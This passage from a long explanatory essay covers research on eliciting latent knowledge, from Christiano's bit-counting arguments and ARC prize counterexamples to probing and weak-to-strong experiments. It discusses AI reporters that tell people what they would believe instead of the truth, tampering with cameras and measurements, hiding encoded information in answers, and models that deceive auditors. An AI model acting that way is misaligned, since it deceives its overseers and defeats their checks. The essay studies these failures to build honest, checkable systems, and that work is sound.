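The second assumption is doubtful because a human predictor only has to locate the text that becomes the label within the world model. In the large set, the careful process writes that text. If the world model already represents the careful process, locating its label might take no more than 1,000 bits, and the pair (careful, careful) would then tie with the honest pair.

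Christiano's answer is that the model doesn't have enough computation to directly simulate a careful process that uses AI assistants as large as the model itself. It would need a shortcut, such as a way to predict the outcome of a game between several copies of itself, and specifying that shortcut takes extra bits. He told a reader that this was probably the most important difference between the two processes, because it was the only way he saw to keep adding complexity as models grow. His biggest concern was that predicting the simple process efficiently might require similar shortcuts.

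The last assumption fails if the simple process's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the corrections all concern hidden objects, and "add whatever is behind the furniture" takes 100 bits. A predictor of the simple process with this patch takes 1,100 bits and fits the large set. Two outputs of this kind would bring the total to *N* + 1,100, which reduces the honest pair's lead from 1,000 bits to 100. The corrections therefore have to be so varied that listing them takes more bits than the developers are willing to lose, and variety is hard to get when every correction needs an investigation.

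A cruder version of the plan needs no bit counts. The developers train a model only on questions that the simple process is sure to answer correctly, then test it on questions where the careful process found a mistake in the simple process's answer. If the model fails, they discard it and train another. A model that predicts the simple process would always fail this test. An honest model would pass, but so would one that predicts the careful process. It would also be extremely wasteful to keep retraining a large model until one passes.

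### Labelling only clear comparisons

The first two steps fail if the labels contain enough foreseeable mistakes. The honest pair leads (careful, careful) by 1,000 bits. If each mistake by the careful process reduces that lead by 5 bits, as in the earlier example of predictable errors, 200 mistakes cancel it. In a data set of a billion labels, that is a rate of two per ten million.

The third step of Christiano's proposal is a set of ideas for getting the number that low. One of them, which he also recommended for open questions, is to include only clear mistakes. Developers would add a comparison of two answers to the data only if they were confident that one was better, so they would do harm only if they confidently rejected a good answer in favour of a worse one.

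Christiano and colleagues later wrote this as a rule. The developers generate an alternative to each answer, then give the answer a penalty of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. The rule is hard to apply to probabilities, because a model that gave the diamond a 10 per cent chance of staying in the vault was not unambiguously wrong if the diamond stayed. The developers can avoid this by having the model imagine many possible outcomes and answer a yes-or-no question about each. The share of yes answers then gives the probability.

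If even the people who later study the video overlook the sixth chair hidden behind the table, the careful process confirms the wrong count. Like other label errors, this one favours the human predictor only if the model knows about the chair and understands why everyone missed it.

A model that understands the mistake might be able to explain it, so the developers could ask why their label might be wrong. If the model answered "there is a sixth chair behind the table, hidden from the camera", they would only have to find this plausible enough to withhold judgement, without locating the chair themselves. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate AI critic to raise such doubts. They expect the task to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both the facts and people's judgements.

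A human predictor might answer the question about mistakes as people would, by saying it sees nothing wrong. A critic avoids this if it is rewarded for finding doubts that people accept, but it may then invent doubts. Christiano considered the possibility that a model would learn to make up elaborate stories about human error. Training wouldn't reward such stories, but it wouldn't penalise plausible ones either. He relied on the first two steps to make the honest answerer the more likely result.

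The more labels training needs, the lower the error rate must be. If 10,000 labels are enough, developers can tolerate any rate well below 1 in 10,000. If they need a billion labels with no mistakes, Christiano and colleagues put the target at about 1 in a billion. Even at exactly that rate, a billion labels have only about a 37 per cent chance of containing no mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues don't think every label needs that much care. If a few labels determine whether training produces an honest model or a human predictor, those labels should have an unusually large effect on what the model says in confusing situations. Developers could search for them by estimating how the model's answers would change without each label, then check or discard the ones that matter most. Christiano and colleagues consider mistakes in the data easier to deal with than the training method's bias. If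 the bias favoured honesty and only a tiny part of the data worked against it, they would think the developers were in a very good position.

### What certainty leaves out

Christiano also recommends not collecting data while a strong adversary is trying to mislead the labellers. He points out that this approach has an advantage over some other safety methods, in which an AI can protect people from manipulation only if it predicts that nobody will manipulate them later. With this approach, the model works in April if the data collected by then are clean, even if someone manipulates the labellers in May.

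But the precaution removes some of the most useful examples. In cases of real blackmail, forged records and doctored footage, the human answer is wrong and the model might have a better one. Developers have to replace these cases with staged or simulated ones, and a model that can tell staged cases from real ones may learn to depart from the human answer only in the staged ones.

Insisting on certainty has a similar effect. In an invented example, the developers start with 1,000 questions and keep those where they are sure which of two answers is better.

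| Kind of question | Collected | Kept | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are right at once | 600 | 600 | Teaches language but no departures |
| People are wrong at first and the careful process corrects them | 100 | 100 | Counts against predicting the simple process |
| The careful process is unsure | 50 | 0 | None |
| The careful process is confident and wrong | 50 | 50 | Favours predicting the careful process |
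| Open questions | 200 | 40 | Rules out clearly bad answers |

Some open questions remain. Two sensible chair designs may be impossible to rank, but anybody can see that a chair made of ice is a worse idea than one made of oak. The 40 remaining comparisons teach the model to avoid obvious mistakes, but not what to choose when informed people disagree or when only the model has the information that would settle the question.

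The 50 confident mistakes do more damage than the 160 missing open questions. Removing doubtful cases doesn't remove these mistakes, because nobody doubts them. The critic is the only part of the third step that targets them directly, so the plan depends heavily on people taking the critic's objections seriously when they feel sure.

### Outcomes and experiments

Developers could avoid relying on opinion by using questions whose answers can later be observed. For example, every analyst may consider a company sound in January, and it may go bankrupt in June. A model that predicts the analysts' answer would be wrong, and the label depends only on what happened to the company. Such examples are plentiful, and in many of them the ordinary human answer is wrong.

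An outcome enters the data set through some record, and a model can learn to predict the record instead of the outcome. The two rarely differ for bankruptcies, because courts seldom record one that didn't happen, but an intruder who breaks into a datacentre may alter the logs. Extra sensors have the same weakness. Developers could hide a second camera in the vault and use its footage only for labelling, but a model that infers where the camera is can predict what both cameras will show and what a person would conclude from the footage. Some questions also have no later outcome to record, such as what Alice was thinking when she paid.

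People can run an experiment instead of waiting for a record. If someone suspects that the diamond is a fake, another AI could propose a test that would expose it. Christiano raised two difficulties. The AI that tampered with the camera may also have tampered with whatever would show the result. And an AI rewarded for producing evidence of tampering could itself tamper during the experiment.

Developers might address the second difficulty by counting steps, if exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than tampering afresh. Christiano's counterexample is an AI for which 10*N* + 100 steps of tampering take *N* steps to expose. Exposing 200 steps of tampering takes 10 steps. Exposing 2,100 steps takes 200, but the AI could instead do 110 steps of new, cruder tampering and expose that in 1 step, for a total of only 111. Counting steps would therefore make the most thorough tampering look safest.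 Christiano claims only that such a case is possible. For everyday questions, such as whether a bridge will bear a load, an experiment gives a label about as trustworthy as any.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers departures that people can confirm more reliably. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, replied that "open" there only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. The announcement was wrong, but finding the papers is a good example of a useful departure. A model that predicted Bloom's answer would have answered "open". A reference to an existing solution was a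 better answer, and Bloom could confirm it by reading the paper.

A formal proof can provide a reliable label even when nobody has solved the problem before. Someone writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Neither fatigue nor the answer mathematicians expected affects the result of the check.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, most of them by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted that people at OpenAI had thought of all the questions, since some were very specific or had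 answers contrary to what experts believed. If a Lean proof shows that the experts were wrong, developers have an example of a correct departure from the human answer, with a label they can trust.

About 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to the repository. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof.

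Some errors came to light almost immediately. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error in one that also affected the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals, while OpenAI says its own audit found it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Either way, the manuscripts had passed whatever checks OpenAI made before publishing them. If OpenAI had used them as training labels the day before the withdrawals, those labels would have contained the mistakes.

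Developers must again rely on expert opinion for the results without a formal proof, and experts may be unable to judge them. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an account by the mathematician Melissa Lee. A senior colleague of hers tried to read the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting, but it was so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about another result, it labelled the result a serious hallucination. That doesn't settle whether the result is wrong, because neither model's answer has been checked.

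International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* contrasts competition problems, which have known answers, with open research questions, where checking is harder and slower. Competition problems are easy to label, but a model that predicts the answers of the people who set them also gets them right, so they don't teach it when to depart from the human answer. Research questions offer more chances for a model to be more accurate than any person, but fewer trustworthy labels.

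A Lean proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether that statement means the same thing as the English one. If a definition is so badly written that no object satisfies it, then "every such object is finite" has a correct but worthless proof. Even when a theorem's truth can be checked mechanically, mathematicians still have to assess its assumptions and significance, as Mint points out.

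### Whether the lesson carries over

Suppose developers train a model on a million formal statements, including many where the proof contradicts what mathematicians expected. The model might learn to report what its own reasoning supports, whatever people think, and then report the blackmailer too. Or it might learn to predict what the proof checker will accept in mathematics and what people will say about everything else.

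The second rule is short because formal statements are easy to recognise, so the instruction to switch might take only 50 bits. That instruction accounts for all the departures at once, so even a million examples can count against the human predictor by at most 50 bits. Adding examples about bankruptcies and laboratory results helps only until the model finds a rule that covers all of them, such as "where some instrument or record will settle the question, predict that, and otherwise predict people". If this rule takes 200 bits, checkable data can count against the human predictor by at most 200 bits, far less than the 9,000-bit disadvantage that the honest answerer starts with by Christiano's figures.

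Mathematical examples also do little to teach a model what ordinary language means. A model could learn to translate perfectly between its own representations and statements about prime numbers without learning when a payment is a loan. It would still have to learn that from the trusted everyday questions, on which the honest answerer and the human predictor agree.

These figures are for a simplicity prior, and a real network may generalise more broadly. Hubinger hopes that a good training procedure will extend honest answers to new kinds of question, and that hope applies here too. An experiment to test this would need questions outside mathematics whose answers the experimenters know but the labellers don't.

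On the bit-counting argument, checkable data are most useful if something else has removed the honest answerer's disadvantage, since even 200 bits are then enough to break the tie. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that richer data in general must be combined with a change to the training method that makes the honest reporter easier to find.

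## Penalties on the answering part and readings of internal activations

Christiano and colleagues looked for such a change in the reporter, the output that answers questions about the vault. Their vault AI searches over possible sequences of actions for the vault's machinery. For each sequence, a predictor uses the footage so far to predict the video that the camera would record next. People rate these videos, and the AI carries out the sequence with the highest-rated video. A convincing fake on the pedestal looks as good on video as the real diamond, so a search over enough sequences may find one that loses the diamond and still gets a top rating.

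Before choosing a sequence, people can ask the reporter whether the diamond will still be on the pedestal. If the answer is no, they can reject the sequence without understanding how the tampering works. If the predictor represents what is at each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), an honest reporter can search the positions for the diamond, then report "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The human simulator (the vault's version of the human predictor) needs only the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude.

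### Penalties and their counterexamples

Training with a penalty minimises

errors on the training questions + penalty on the reporter.

If the labels are flawless, only the penalty determines which of the two reporters training produces. For each penalty, Christiano and colleagues explain why it might favour the honest reporter, then look for a predictor for which it would fail.

**Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a person's whole way of reasoning about the world, whereas an honest reporter only needs a translation between human concepts and the predictor's representations. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour honesty. (The earlier calculation in bits gave the opposite result because it assumed that the world model already contained the people.) But the size of the simulator depends only on the person, while the translation may grow with the predictor. Suppose, with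 invented figures, that simulating a person takes a million bits and translating from a predictor that represents solid objects takes 10,000. If each move to a lower level of physics multiplies the size of the translation by ten, it takes 100,000 bits from molecules, a million from atoms and ten million from fields. The penalty then favours the simulator when the predictor represents fields.

A penalty on **computation time** could favour the honest reporter, which might only have to look up where the diamond is, while the simulator has to reason from the video every time. Here too, a large enough predictor could make translation slow, because even a little work on each of 10¹³ variables adds up. However, the honest reporter can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues found this penalty more promising than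 the one on complexity. It fails if the training questions are easy to reason about, because the simulator then answers them quickly too. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because both reporters could fail on them, as they might with an encrypted message. Developers would need questions on which honest translation saves a lot of time, and nobody has shown how to collect them.

The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes the final video. Developers could penalize the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, to discourage it from depending on what people would see. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a picture and takes the diamond, and the picture tears an hour later. An honest reporter can answer once the predictor has computed the theft, but a reporter that simulates a person's answer also needs the predictor to compute the tear,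 because that is when a person would notice.

The counterexample is a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, a reporter can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe finishes earlier than an honest one. This shortcut causes no errors in training, where people's beliefs are correct.

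**Working with many predictors.** An honest reporter might find the diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which gives nonsense if another predictor uses those variables for something else. The simulator only needs to find the video, so it works with many predictors. A penalty on the number of predictors a reporter works with should therefore penalize the simulator more. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by containing a description of one predictor and answering in gibberish when used with any other. The description takes few bits if the predictor is simple to describe, such as a simulation of many atoms under a few laws.

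**Inconsistency.** Developers could also compare the reporter's answers across many scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical but tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. A human simulator could avoid this by giving answers that are consistent across all the scenes people might compare. This could take a lot of computation, perhaps more than honest translation. But the amount depends mainly on what people can check, so with a large enough predictor, honest translation might again be slower. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think a suitable consistency check may exist.

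Most of these counterexamples keep the person fixed and make the predictor as large or strange as needed. They show that a penalty can fail, but give little information about how often it would fail with real networks. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

### Rewarding answers that vary

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. ARC's *ELK prize results* groups most of the proposals by the counterexample that defeats them.

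In one group of entries, developers would reward a reporter whose answers vary more, because the human simulator can't distinguish scenes that look the same on camera. Developers might reward answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. In a hypothetical set of 100 scenes that look identical, the diamond is missing from 10. A person watching would put the chance of a theft at 10 per cent. The randomising simulator reports a theft in about 10 of the scenes, so its answers vary as much as an honest reporter's. But it picks those scenes without regard to what happened, so on average only one of its ten theft reports is right. The randomness rarely causes errors in training, because people are nearly certain about the training scenes and a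 random draw from their beliefs nearly always matches the recorded answer.

Other entrants proposed rewarding answers only if they are useful, for example if a second AI can use them to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers are hard to use in this way. But a reporter could hide information for the second AI in its wording. If developers allowed only fixed answers, the reporter could encode the information in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could leave out such obviously irrelevant questions, but people also can't check whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter could encode information in that answer too.

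Another proposal is to train a series of slightly stronger predictors and update the reporter a little for each. This resembles the hope that a model which starts out honest will stay honest. Translation may be the easiest option for the weakest predictor, and small updates to it may then always be easier than switching to simulation. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, separate way of representing the world. The honest reporter would then need a whole new translation at once, so it might be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part, which would leave the reporter honest about only some of what the predictor represents.

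### Probes on tampered measurements

These counterexamples concern imagined predictors, but researchers can also look inside existing language models. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that developers fit to the activations, usually by learning a weight for each number and adding up the weighted numbers. Using a probe this simple puts a very strict limit on the reporter's complexity, because it can find the truth only if a weighted sum of activations reveals it.

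*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) recreates the vault in short Python programs, as a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". The robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the shine and the description. All three measurements then wrongly indicate that the diamond is there.

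The researchers fine-tuned a model to predict the measurements and tried to extract from it whether the diamond was really there. They had 5,000 trusted examples without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10 per cent of which were successful fakes. The techniques could use the measurements but not the true answers for the untrusted examples. Each technique's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake, so guessing would score 0.5.

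The simplest probe learns from the trusted examples alone. On those examples "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements will be positive" are the same thing, so it can learn either. The researchers tried several ways to push it towards the truth:

- One probe learns from botched tampering. If the shine is right but the hardness is wrong, something odd has happened, and the activations may contain signs of it that also occur when tampering succeeds.
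- Another method first removes what the activations reveal about the measurements. If *d* is the average activation for examples with all measurements positive minus the average for the rest, scaled to length 1, the method replaces each activation *a* with *a* − (*a* · *d*)*d*. It then fits a probe on the trusted examples, in the hope that the remaining information concerns the diamond itself.

On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in their text that none of the four comes close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their summary table they list all four as coming close. They also built three less tidy datasets, with mixed results. One contained stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditors. Probes trained on the trusted examples scored well below 0.5 on these stories, so they tended to rank the fakes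 above the real successes. In another dataset, the model had to recognise faulty functions that pass their tests, such as an "addition" function that returns twice its first input and is tested only on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. None of the new techniques beat the simple baselines here.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, got more encouraging results with models that they had trained to make mistakes. They fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, giving 96 models. Each model learnt to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, a model given a "Bob" prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too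 high, so it should reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78.

The researchers then fitted probes to activations from prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. On the same kind of ranking score, the floor, based on Bob's answers, was 0.53 and the ceiling, based on Alice's, was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, about 75 per cent of the way from the floor to the ceiling. So the models usually still computed the right answer while giving Bob's wrong one.

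Probes on the middle layers tended to keep tracking the right answer, but probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the layer using a rule that developers could apply without knowing the answers to the hard questions. They took the earliest layer whose advantage over guessing was at least 95 per cent of the best layer's, measured on questions like those used for training.

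They also tested a method that learns what the probes' outputs at all the layers normally look like on Alice's easy questions, then flags prompts that produce an unusual pattern. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of 0.95. Developers would then know that the model was working in an unusual way, but not what the right answer was.

### Models that read activations

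Both studies are from 2023, used models that are small by today's standards, and needed a new probe for each kind of question. More recent work trains a language model to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in English, which is closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built such readers for four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. They take an activation *v* from the model under study and add it to the reader's own activation *h* at a placeholder in the prompt, after scaling it to the same length:

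*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖.

The reader learns from about a million examples. Some are questions about the hidden instructions the other model received, some are yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement is true, and the rest are tasks of predicting the words before or after the place where the activations came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their readers on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one set, each model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The reader named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, the model follows a coded instruction without revealing it, and the reader was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. These are good results for a reader that had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, but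 a tool that misses the secret word about four times in five can't replace an honest answer. Methods that don't look inside the model remained competitive. The best of them has the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is", and the readers matched or beat it on only two of the three kinds of secret.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with interpreting such scores, which it calls text inversion. A reader may use the activations to reconstruct the text that the other model was processing, and then answer from that text. It could then seem to have read the model's knowledge when it had only read the prompt. Text inversion can't easily explain the secret-word result, because the word isn't in the prompt. The result for coded instructions is more open to doubt, because the prompt contains the instruction in an encoding that a capable language model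 may be able to decode. The paper's proposed remedies include better training conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text that the model under study has written itself. It identifies a better version of the word-prediction task as the likely source of the largest gains.

Text inversion matters for the vault because the human simulator does much the same with the video. An activation reader that recovers the text and then draws the obvious conclusion would, like the simulator, miss whatever its source conceals.

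### What is true and what people believe

Even a probe that does not depend on the model's output may track something other than the truth. Language models learn from human writing, so their activations probably also represent what people generally believe. A probe fitted to questions that people answer correctly could be tracking either the truth or common belief.

| Case | Truth | Model's answer | What an informed person would say |
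|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 = 68, with Alice's name | True | True | True |
| 23 + 45 = 68, with Bob's name | True | False | True |
| "The diamond is safe", after an undetectable theft | False | True | True |

The experiment with Alice and Bob covers the first two rows. It separates the truth from what the model will output and, on some datasets, from Bob's opinion, because the prompt asks what Bob thinks. But informed people know the right answers to these questions, so a probe that tracked informed opinion would have done just as well as one that tracked the truth. The same is true of the secret-keeping models, because the experimenters knew the secrets.

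The tampering benchmarks come closest to the third row. Somebody who saw only the measurements would believe the diamond was safe, so a probe that detects the fakes has found more than that person's belief. The evidence is limited because anyone who could follow the program's code would notice the theft. The results were also much weaker than for Alice and Bob, and on the stories some probes generalised in the wrong direction. This fits the objection but doesn't prove it, because some other feature of the stories could have misled the probes.

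A more direct test would fit a probe to questions that people get right, then try it on questions that most people get wrong but the experimenters can answer correctly. Popular misconceptions could supply such questions, but experts have usually corrected them in print, so a probe that tracks expert opinion rather than truth would also pass. Results published after the model's training ended would be better, as long as the model can work them out and experts expected something else. None of these experiments includes such a test.

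Developers could also fit a probe to what people say, including on questions that people get wrong, and reject any truth probe that resembles it. Some entrants for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prizes proposed something similar for reporters. ARC objected that training could produce a scrambled human simulator that such a comparison would not detect. This objection is strongest when the penalty is part of training and can shape the reporter. It is weaker against probes that developers fit after training, because the model has had no chance to adapt to them.

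*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves an impossibility theorem for training that depends only on behaviour. The theorem does not cover penalties or probes, but a probe fitted to human labels can still be ambiguous in the same way. Fitting a weighted sum to a middle layer favours some probes over others, and with Alice and Bob it favoured the right ones. Whether it would do so on questions that people get wrong depends on how a network represents human error. Experiments with deliberately faulty labels can examine this more directly.

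## Experiments with faulty, weak or easy labels

### Questions about French sentences

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (July 2021), Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether a model trained to answer honestly where people can check its answers will also answer honestly where they can't. The experiment starts with a model like GPT-3 that has learnt to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. The developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences.

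Some questions are about grammar, some about the meanings of words, and some about tone, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad. Suppose the developers know no French. They can check answers about grammar and meaning with a textbook and a dictionary, but they can't check answers about tone. The model must have learned something about tone, because tone affects which words come next. The developers train it to answer the questions about grammar and meaning accurately, then see how it answers the questions about tone.

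| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives plausible answers | trained | trained | trained |
| Gives accurate answers | trained | trained | held back |

In the experiment, bilingual speakers would mark the answers about tone, but the developers wouldn't use those marks in training. Some kinds of question may be harder than others, so Christiano suggested comparing, on the same kind of question, a model trained on it with a model that wasn't.

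Christiano guessed that accurate answers in two columns would not be enough alone, but was more hopeful if the developers also trained for plausibility, the middle row. Someone who knows no French can see that "*en colère* means 'angry'" is the wrong kind of answer to "Is the author angry or sad?", and can penalise it. A model that passes this training either reports the tone or has learnt to make up convincing answers. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50 per cent.

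The small number of columns is deliberate. Networks usually generalise better from a thousand kinds of example than from three, but Christiano thought the real problem has only a few large steps. These steps go from questions people answer quickly to ones that need careful thought, then to ones people get right only after a thorough investigation, then to ones nobody gets right.

If models learnt to give convincing answers that weren't honest, he would count that against the most optimistic views of alignment, and he thought honest answers should make pessimists less worried. He didn't expect a model like GPT-3 to become a human predictor, though, so a failure would more likely have an ordinary cause that researchers could study. If the models answered honestly, the human predictor would be the main remaining reason for pessimism.

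His biggest concern was that the text such a model learns from contains many honest answers about French but little convincing nonsense about it. A language model might therefore pass for a reason that no longer applies when no human knows the answer. He would have found the result more convincing with a system that plays Go or StarCraft and learns to explain its games without reading anything about them.

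A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* doubted that developers should rely on honesty generalising, and preferred to help people supervise the hard questions directly. Christiano agreed that a negative result would not count against that approach. He described his own hope as imitative generalisation, but thought it closely connected to the experiment because a *z* that looks much like a neural network raises the same question of how networks generalise.

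### Weak supervisors and strong students

The best-known early experiments replaced the person with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

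(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 and the ceiling model 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would also be right 60 per cent of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

The researchers, at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

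| Task | Share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

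Students did better than their supervisors in almost every test, so training on faulty labels doesn't have to produce a copy of the labeller. But the students did copy some mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found that students agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 70 per cent, both are wrong on at least 10 per cent.

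When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student often improved for a while and then got worse as it fitted the supervisor's errors, all within its first pass through the data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also warns against training the student for too long. It proves that, for tasks with numerical outputs and under certain assumptions, the student does better than its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree.

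Burns and colleagues encouraged disagreement by adding a confidence term. For a yes-or-no question *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the student's probability of "yes" and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) the supervisor's. Let *f̂*(*x*) be 1 if *f*(*x*) is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. The student minimises

(1 − α) · CE(*f*(*x*), *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*)) + α · CE(*f*(*x*), *f̂*(*x*)),

where CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for differing from a target. This is the same as training on a blended target, (1 − α)*f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) + α*f̂*(*x*). The weight α rises from 0 early in training to as much as 0.75. At that weight, if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 10 per cent but the student is above the threshold, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775. Training then pushes the student towards "yes" against the supervisor's advice.

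With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share recovered on the language benchmarks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80, mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. However, the term strengthens whatever answers the student already tends to give, so if the student had already become a human predictor, the term would reinforce its tendency to answer as people would.

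Burns and colleagues acknowledge that two features of their set-up make it easier than the problem Christiano described. First, the student's earlier training had not taught it to imitate small language models, and larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. A large model trained on human writing will probably be much better at predicting human mistakes than the student was at predicting its supervisor's. Second, the student had probably seen many of these tasks in the human writing it was trained on, so the supervisor's labels may have done little more than bring out what it already knew.

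An image experiment removes the second advantage. The student was a simple classifier on top of a network that had learnt from unlabelled pictures, so the network's training included no examples of people naming what a picture shows. The supervisor was right 56.6 per cent of the time, the student 64.2 per cent, and the ceiling was 74.9 per cent. The student therefore recovered about 42 per cent of the gap. The knowledge was latent in the network, although people can also recognise the objects in the pictures.

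### Why random mistakes are a weaker test

A student can do better than its labels simply because their mistakes cancel out. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 training questions are short and 2,000 are long. Two labellers are each 80 per cent accurate, but one makes mistakes at random, while the other gets every short question right and every long one wrong.

| | Random mistakes | Systematic mistakes |
|---|---|---|
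| Correct labels on short questions | 6,400 of 8,000 | 8,000 of 8,000 |
| Correct labels on long questions | 1,600 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 |
| Correct answers from a student that learns the usual label for each kind | 10,000 of 10,000 | 8,000 of 10,000 |

In the first column, the right answer is the best prediction of the label on every question, so more data makes the student more accurate. In the second, the wrong answer is the best prediction on long questions, so more data increases the student's confidence in it. The human predictor has an advantage only when the mistakes are systematic, as in the earlier calculation in bits.

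Burns and colleagues compared systematic and random label errors in a simplified experiment on science questions. The student was a linear classifier that used features from inside a language model. Its supervisor used only some of the same features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it ended up little better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels, randomly flipped to match the supervisor's accuracy, it did substantially better than its labels. When they added random flips to the supervisor's labels, the student recovered to about the supervisor's original accuracy, filtering out the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

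Another OpenAI test made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's verdict into each prompt ("I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same with "incorrect"). The average share of the gap recovered by plain fine-tuning fell from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. With the confidence term it fell from about 80 per cent to about 5 per cent, though the results varied widely between tasks. The students did worst in this test. Of the OpenAI experiments, it is the closest to the situation that favours the human predictor, except that a model that understands people well would have to work out their opinion instead of reading it in the prompt.

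### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can avoid systematic errors in the labels by labelling only easy questions. The honest answerer and the human predictor then fit the labels equally well, as in the theorem by Friedl and colleagues. Experiments can show what actual training methods do in this case.

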